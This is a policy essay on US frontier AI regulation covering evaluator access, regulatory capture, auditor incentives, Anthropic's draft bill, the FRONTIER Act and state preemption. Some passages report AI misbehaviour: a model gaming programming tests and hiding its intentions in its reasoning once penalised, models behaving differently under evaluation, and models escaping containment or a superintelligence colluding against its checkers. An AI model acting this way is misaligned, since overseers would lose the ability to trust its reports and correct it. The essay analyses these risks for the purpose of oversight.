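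Companies grant all this access voluntarily, still decide much of its scope, and pay some of the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Congress could make the access compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed verification organisations, and could forbid companies from punishing employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

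### Questions without an agreed test

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that even a regulator with enough experts and the ability to see everything would lack an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The paper examines OpenAI's proposal for compulsory government testing before release. Under that proposal, the American center would develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure.

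Lacking a method for evaluating models can weaken a law even if everyone obeys it. Under OpenAI's proposal, the center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If the center could finish 12 evaluations a year and companies released 30 models, 18 would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Under Amodei's plan, a failed test could stop a release, but officials would still have to decide what counted as failure.

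Testers have made more progress on narrower questions, such as whether a model finds software flaws, which they can measure fairly directly. The American center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it favours dangers that testers already know how to demonstrate.

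Testing agents is harder because a test that checks only the final result can miss mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor told AP that an agent might book the correct flight but make a huge mistake in the process. Models can also behave differently during tests. GovInsider quotes Wallich's warning that some risks appear only once companies and governments are using a system.

### Rules that punish disclosure

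People can learn something about what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, showed that training can make this reasoning less informative. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan to do so. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

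A law that fined companies for every escape they reported would encourage them to search less. Suppose a careful developer searches all its records and finds 20 escapes in a year, while a careless one checks a small sample and finds two. If the fine were $1 million per escape, the careful developer would pay $20 million and the careless one $2 million.

A better rule would fine companies for failing to search or for hiding what they found, and be more lenient with those that reported promptly. American aviation works partly like this. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for a reported violation that was unintentional and did not involve an accident or a crime.

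Comparing a company to a model is imperfect, because executives know that lying to a regulator can be a crime and that their employees can expose them. Even so, legislators cannot remove every incentive to hide a problem. They could waive a fine for a company that reported a dangerous model, but they could hardly promise to leave the model running.

### Whether AI could help regulators

AI could make up for some of the shortage of experts. It can read transcripts far faster than people, and it is good at research whose results can be clearly scored, as Anthropic's trial on an open safety problem showed. But a regulator also has to make judgements that can't be scored automatically, such as whether a company's safety plan is likely to work.

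A regulator could check a model's judgement before relying on it. For example, it could give the model 100 pairs of safety plans, ask which plan in each pair is better, and compare the answers with experts' choices. A model that agreed with the experts on 60 pairs might seem to have some skill.

Someone tossing a coin would score at least 60 about 3 percent of the time. If the regulator tried 20 models that were all guessing, there would be about a 44 percent chance that at least one reached 60. The regulator would therefore have to test the top scorer again on new pairs before trusting it.

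Experts disagree with one another, so their choices would be an imperfect standard, and comparing plans is a different task from certifying a model. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, so regulators should not assume that a model that excels at mathematics can also judge a safety plan. For now, regulators would do better to use AI to search for evidence and let people make the final judgment. They should also avoid relying on a single developer's models, which might share the faults of the system being examined.

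### Overseeing something far more capable

Some people think that no amount of staff, access or research would let humans oversee a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough equality of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. For example, most voters are not economists, but they can follow a central bank's explanations, listen to its critics and look at its record.

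Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited powers of government and finds that it fails four of six tests of good institutions. Better design might fix two of the failures, for instance by limiting which decisions the system may make. The other two look much harder, because people could neither understand its reasons nor effectively contest its decisions. Existing safeguards normally back each other up, so a court can step in when a legislature fails. Rost expects them to weaken together under a superintelligence, since they all need somebody who can tell whether the system is behaving well. A regulator inspecting a superintelligence would need the same ability.

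A second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for signs of this in six existing arrangements. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is at one end. Its maker keeps the formula secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered the company to disclose it. With frontier models, an inspector who has full access to the weights still cannot tell whether a model is adjusting its behaviour to pass a test. Rost assigned all the ratings alone. Rost also concedes that the most capable systems have some of the weakest oversight institutions, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or weak oversight causes the trouble.

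The main reply is that institutions already control bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) takes American administrative law as a model. A judge who cannot do an agency's science can still ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. Congress can also limit an agency to a specific task. Caputo would apply similar rules to AI systems that help govern AI. For example, a model might propose the level of risk at which a full evaluation becomes compulsory, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

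These procedures work partly because an agency has rivals who understand its subject. When an agency misreads a study, a company or a university can hire scientists to say so in court. If only a superintelligence understood a question, a judge would have to rely on other AI systems to check its answer, and they might share its mistakes or cooperate with it. Caputo suggests that people could read a model's reasoning to find its true motives, perhaps more reliably than they can with human officials. That depends on the reasoning accurately reflecting those motives, and OpenAI's experiment with penalties showed how training can make it misleading.

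Some evidence suggests that weaker supervisors can guide stronger systems. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong, but on language tasks GPT-4 still performed well above its supervisor and close to the level of GPT-3.5. The experiment did not involve a model that deceived its supervisor, the case that matters most for superintelligence.

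People can also check some answers that they could never have found. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, even when recovering them from their product would take centuries. If researchers could turn safety into a question of this kind, a less capable regulator could verify a superintelligence's proof. Nobody has yet stated "this model will not turn against us" in a form that anyone could check so easily.

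The argument from unequal ability is therefore strongest against laws that would let a developer build a superintelligence once an inspector approved it. It is much weaker against a limit on computation, because an inspector can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without understanding the model. Officials would still have to keep lowering that limit as algorithms improved.

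## Whether the industry shapes the rules that bind it

Even a regulator that could judge a model correctly would achieve little if the model's developer had shaped the rules, picked the inspectors or won over the politicians in charge. Sacks accuses the big laboratories of this kind of regulatory capture, saying they want strict rules that keep out rivals. Many safety advocates also accuse the laboratories of capture, but say they want weak rules.

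### Theories of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler explained why an industry might welcome its own regulation. A rule can matter a lot to a few companies and hardly at all to anyone else. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 340 million Americans and gives the money to four companies. Each company gains $85 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no citizen has much reason to fight it over a dollar. Stigler expected industries to use this advantage mainly to keep out competitors.

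Later scholars described subtler kinds of influence. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI these are mostly the dominant companies. In "information capture", companies submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. In "cultural capture", officials come to share the industry's views, and can sincerely argue its case, because they went to the same universities as people in the industry, move in the same circles or admire its success.

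Capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict. Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture" and think it is probably now much more common than attempts to build barriers against rivals. Corrosive capture is also more worrying if superintelligence is dangerous. Barriers would make the leading companies richer and more powerful, but would at least leave fewer laboratories to watch.

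Other groups besides AI companies have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies among those whose livelihoods AI could threaten. A central regulator might end up protecting these groups instead of the public.

People tend to see regulatory capture everywhere because the idea explains so much. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) gives the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the public while supervising the railways only in name. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

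Carpenter and Moss would require three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. A statement of what the public interest required, specific enough for evidence to contradict it.
2. Proof that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Proof that the industry intended the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Many popular accounts of industry influence fail the third condition. After large textile companies had paid to meet limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to relax the limits. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the companies now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might equally have survived because the public liked them, or because American rules are hard to change.

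### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts feared weak rules, or none, more than barriers to competition, but most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

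The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Even specialists would therefore struggle to agree on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any of the three state laws existed.

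Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances and concluded that governments should treat capture as an emergency.

The count depends heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

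The list also goes beyond what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. It includes breaking or misreading copyright and privacy laws, which can harm people without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show any of the mechanisms changed a rule. Their study is a useful catalogue of tactics to look for, but the count of 249 mostly reflects what journalists had noticed.

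*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of information capture more directly. American agencies must usually invite public comments before issuing a rule, so a company could try to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. The paper analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

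This counts against one version of the theory. But a company whose executives can call a minister has little need to submit a heavily footnoted public comment, and nobody publishes records of those calls.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies have been spending more on politics. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and Wei and colleagues report that industry employed 85 percent of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. These sums are small for such a company, but a small budget can have a large effect if officials already depend on the company for information.

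Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Meta put $65 million into politics before the midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes.

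AI companies and their leaders have often failed to get the policies they wanted, despite their money. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that several large technology companies had wanted. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws on frontier AI. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. Within months of the inauguration he was publicly attacking the president's main budget bill, which passed anyway.

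New York's RAISE Act is the best candidate for a law that the industry succeeded in weakening. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the prohibition.

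If the public interest required strong protection against catastrophe, policy moved away from the public interest and towards what industry groups had lobbied for. Lobbying may explain the change, but Governor Hochul may also have wanted New York's law to match California's so that companies would face one standard. The final text fits both explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing what the companies asked for, when they asked, and which changes her office had already planned.

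### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own federal AI bill in Congress. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

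These provisions resemble FRONTIER's, but the draft gives the government much less power.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | The Under Secretary must write them and keep them current | Almost none |
| Who may halt a model | The commerce secretary, with court review of final orders | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Assessors of the largest developers | Need a government licence, which officials can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department |

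In Mowshowitz's roundup of first reactions, Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought it would protect people less than existing law does. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the draft didn't require weighing the harm of leaving the model running.

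The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company's position at the time, that Congress should not override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework of June 2026. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, found the federal draft weaker than that framework, yet the draft would have overridden parts of the state laws.

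Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, partly defended the company. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and noted that other frontier laboratories had not proposed a bill. The draft would give evaluators better access to information than FRONTIER would, and keep them working continuously. He also found it reasonable to limit the power to write rules and shut down models, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse it. Anthropic had experienced something like this in June, when the government forced it to suspend two models. But Bullock found it hard to excuse the lack of licensing, because without it evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

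Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to narrow the override of state laws and said the company was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". He defended the role of the courts as protection against abuse, though he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also pointed to two provisions added since June, which would let a court halt a model's internal use and require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems.

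Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but thought the rest of the answer missed the point. He argued that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. The draft does let a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the developer, which could be quick. But the department would need good evidence to persuade the judge, and most of it would probably come from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

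Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles that are much closer to what the critics wanted, but he did not attach a bill.

Carpenter and Moss's test does not yet support a finding of capture here. Critics can reasonably use Anthropic's June framework as the standard for the public interest, since the company wrote it. Under the framework, as Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The draft required an imminent catastrophe and a judge's agreement before the government could do so, which moved it towards the developers' interest on this point, though it moved away from that interest on internal use.

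The second condition is not met, because Congress has not passed anything and so no policy has changed. The closest thing to an effect is a reported delay in the Senate. Newsquawk (2026) relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. The company reportedly objected to letting the Commerce Department seek injunctions, but also pushed for more public disclosure of risks. If the report is right, one company held up a deal between leading senators of both parties.

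Nobody disputes that Anthropic acted deliberately, but people disagree about whether it was protecting its business or protecting itself from an administration that had already treated it badly. It may have been doing both. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft covers only the largest developers. Sacks's version of capture therefore fits the draft poorly, and if Anthropic was attempting capture, it was trying to weaken the rules.

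Better evidence will come in 2027. If Congress takes up FRONTIER again and removes the licensing of assessors or the secretary's power to act without a judge, the drafts and the lobbyists' letters may show who proposed the change. Anthropic can make the charge much less plausible by lobbying for Amodei's five principles as hard as it promoted the October draft.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

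Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. FRONTIER has the same rule for its yearly auditors. This prevents outright bribes, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still not be hired again.

Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year from a developer and has found a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it has a 50 percent chance of losing next year's contract, an expected loss of $10 million. If it plays the fault down, it has a 5 percent chance of being found out and losing $50 million, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The evaluator therefore expects to lose less money by playing the fault down, even though the developer never threatened anyone.

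In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The trial covered 473 factories over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
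- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A separate team repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, audits reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particulate emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors recorded a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

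The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model would escape human control. The lesson applies best to facts that someone can recheck, such as whether a developer ran a test, kept its monitoring on or left out an unfavourable result.

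FRONTIER, a text from the U.S. House of Representatives, already contains some of the necessary safeguards. It would require officials to revoke the licence of an independent verification organization (IVO) if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the fault and recommended a proper remedy. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings.

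But each developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill does not require a different organisation to carry out the second check. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. This protection may persuade organisations to enter a risky business, but it also removes one reason for them to be thorough.

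Congress could come closer to the Gujarat system by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs, pay them from a fund that all large developers paid into, and pick another IVO at random to repeat parts of their work. There might be only three or four qualified IVOs, so a developer would soon know them all. Assignment would still help, because a developer could not dismiss an IVO for giving it bad news.

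The evaluators who already work inside laboratories face a similar conflict. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. A ban on joining a developer for two years after evaluating it would reduce the temptation, but it might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

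### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

CSIS finds that American state laws and bills, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, are converging on safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Developers know their systems best and can revise a framework faster than legislators can amend a law, but this approach also lets them decide how extensive their obligations to the public will be, without lobbying anyone.

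Suppose one company promises to stop training any model that can break into a bank, and another promises to "consider appropriate action". Both develop such a model and keep training it. Under California law, the first company could be fined $1 million for breaking its framework, while the second has complied with its own. The first company can avoid a fine next time by copying the second's wording.

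Outside standards may not help much if the regulated companies write them. FRONTIER would require each framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices. There are so few frontier developers that a practice could stop being widely accepted if three or four of them dropped it. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would be the main protection against this, so it matters a great deal that Anthropic's draft provides for almost no rulemaking.

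A compromise in one law can also become the starting point for the next. Cimino said that Anthropic took the threshold for catastrophe in its draft directly from California law. California's legislators had settled on that threshold before AI agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone, and Cimino conceded that it was probably time to revisit it.

Companies also helped shape Europe's code of practice. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. But the final code kept the part that matters most for superintelligence. Companies that sign its safety chapter must still assess the risk of losing control of a model.

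### Regulators who answer to the president

A regulator can resist the industry and still serve the president's political interests. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules and license the IVOs. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice. The secretary alone could therefore spare a friendly company or suspend an unfriendly one, against the judgement of the government's own experts. The White House has already intervened in a technical office by removing the head of the American testing center after four days.

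Congress has traditionally protected regulators from such pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 Trump fired one of that commission's members, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while her case continued, even before its 2026 ruling on removal protections. Legislators who want an independent AI regulator would be unwise to rely only on protecting its members from dismissal.

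Lawmakers could make sure that no single official controls all the information. FRONTIER partly does this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules. California's attorney general could then act on a report that federal officials preferred to ignore. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal case ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay the state's case by filing a weak one and pursuing it slowly.

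## Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

Nearly every AI law that could pass soon would be too weak to stop a superintelligence by itself, so its value depends largely on what it leads to. It might make a stricter law easier to pass, because officials would get to know the industry, compulsory reports would reveal frightening incidents, and politicians would get used to regulating AI. Or it might take the place of a stricter law by letting politicians tell worried voters that they had already acted.

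Dickens takes both possibilities seriously and would rather campaign for strong laws, but argues that advocates lost little by endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. That is not quite true of the RAISE Act, since the New York governor's version replaced a stricter one that legislators had already passed.

A weak law's effect on later laws can easily outweigh its direct effect. Suppose a strong law would halve the risk of catastrophe and has a 20 percent chance of passing, while a weak law would cut the risk by 2 percent. Without the weak law, the expected reduction is 10 percent. If passing the weak law lowered the strong law's chance to 15 percent, the expected reduction would fall to 9.2 percent, so the weak law would do net harm. If it raised that chance to 25 percent, the expected reduction would be 14 percent.

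Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, researchers asked Californian homeowners to put a huge, ugly sign about safe driving on their front lawns. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks before. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect. Dickens considers their paper the most rigorous research on the question, and reports that the evidence was mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect.

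Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence about legislatures. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has many members with competing interests, some of whom leave before the next vote, while lobbyists try to influence the rest. A law also differs from a small favour, such as putting a sign in a window, because it can create an agency. Dickens found historical examples of weak laws that were followed by strong ones and of weak laws that were not. Even when a strong law did follow, a shift in public opinion might have caused both laws.

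### American drug law

American drug law started weak and became strong. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed public outcry over *The Jungle* and over worthless and poisonous patent medicines. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not make companies test them. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not even forbid false claims that a medicine could cure a disease.

Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but Congress still had not passed it four years later, when a Tennessee company began selling a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested its safety, and no law required such tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained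 alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, though they could normally go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

The next change came in 1962. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, but his colleagues had weakened it. After news of the birth defects broke, Congress passed a stronger version that required companies to prove a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval.

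The early laws did help. The FDA, which grew out of the office that enforced the 1906 act, tracked down most of the elixir, and Kelsey relied on powers from the 1938 act. But the laws came 32 and 24 years apart, and both times reform stalled until a disaster revived it. The 1906 act may have delayed a better law by making the problem look solved.

The United States could learn from the elixir because it killed fewer than one American in a million. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to pass a stronger law. If AI law also needed two disasters to become strong enough, and each had a 10 percent chance of leaving no survivors, the chance of surviving both would be 81 percent. With a 50 percent chance each, it would be 25 percent.

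Thalidomide is a more hopeful precedent, because Congress acted on a disaster that had mostly happened in other countries. AI has had near misses too, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but legislators would have to respond to one before a final disaster.

### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

In California, a weak law followed the failure of a strong bill. In 2024, legislators passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. This was the substitution argument, used against the stronger bill. He then consulted experts, who recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

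This sequence looks more like what psychologists call the "door-in-the-face" effect than its opposite, the foot-in-the-door effect. People who have just refused a large request are often more willing to grant a smaller one. Campaigning for a strong law may therefore help a weak one pass, whether or not the weak law leads to a strong one.

Since then, most of the major proposals have become stricter. Illinois added a yearly audit. In June 2026 the Great American AI Act, the draft that became FRONTIER, copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word and added licensed assessors. FRONTIER added emergency orders in July, less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that supporters always meant the state laws as a foundation for later efforts.

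SB 53 also exposed its own weaknesses. Bullock points out that xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. This gives legislators a concrete reason to set minimum standards, as FRONTIER would.

But SB 53 may not have caused the stricter proposals, though it provided some of their wording. FRONTIER's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has written that Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed unprecedented hacking ability in April 2026, persuaded her to support the June draft. In New York, SB 53 may have led to a weaker law by giving the governor a milder one to copy.

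Other states have also weakened their AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, its governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

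Modest bills can also fail. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53. A committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia plans to try again.

### How a federal law could reduce protection

A weak state law leaves other states free to do better. A weak federal law can stop them through preemption. Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text of FRONTIER, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that placed new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas:

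- disclosure of catastrophic risks and of how a developer manages them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports of safety incidents.

These are the main duties in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three as examples of what the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

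The list does not clearly include bans on releasing dangerous models, such as the ban New York dropped. A state might therefore be able to pass such a ban, but not to require audits of whether companies obey it. A developer could also argue that the ban conflicts with the federal system for restricting models.

Preemption could also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for federal assessors would take years to develop. If FRONTIER became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make developers follow their safety frameworks, but the federal duty to have a framework would not begin until 1 March 2028. Congress could close the gap by overriding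 each state duty only when its federal replacement took effect.

The courts could make such a gap permanent. A developer might argue that having to publish its views on risk violates the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. If a court struck down FRONTIER's reporting duties on similar grounds, the ban on state laws might stay in force, leaving neither federal nor state rules in those areas.

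FRONTIER has no severability clause, which would say what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. An ordinary clause would tell courts to keep the rest, making it more likely that the preemption of state law would survive without the federal duties. Courts usually keep the rest anyway, unless they conclude that Congress would not have passed it alone. To argue that Congress would not have passed the preemption alone, states could cite the sponsors' summary, which describes the preemption as matching the functions that the act takes over. Congress could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence that ends the preemption in any area where a court strikes down the federal duties.

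### The case for one national standard

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Trahan and Obernolte argued in June that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), adds that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) cites Schruers's example of online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

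CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general. Replacing only the three frontier laws would save far less, because they are much alike and mainly affect a few very large companies.

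Bullock makes a better case for federal law. Illinois gives no agency clear power to write detailed rules for auditors, whereas the Commerce Department has decades of experience running complex programmes and could set real standards. Bullock would accept federal duties that replaced equivalent state ones. He opposed the June draft because it would have overridden far more state law, and Congress might then have left an inadequate framework in place indefinitely.

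FRONTIER's narrower preemption answers much of the first objection. On 19 November Trahan went further, announcing that a new version would use "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and it may be hard to tell which state laws are more protective. For example, if a state required a report within 24 hours but only after a death, and the federal law required one within 72 hours after any escape, each would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid this comparison by letting states add any duty that a company could obey along with its federal duties.

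### Prospects after the midterms

FRONTIER had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will by then hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

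Any AI law passed before 2029 will therefore probably need Trump's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this as a chance for light-touch rules. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

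Republicans may demand preemption in return for their votes, and preemption carries the greatest danger that a weak law will take the place of stronger ones. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states in November, so several states could soon pass stricter laws. A weak federal law would add some protection at little risk if it left them free to do so, but with strict preemption it could block them just as they were ready to act.

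### Laws that tighten themselves

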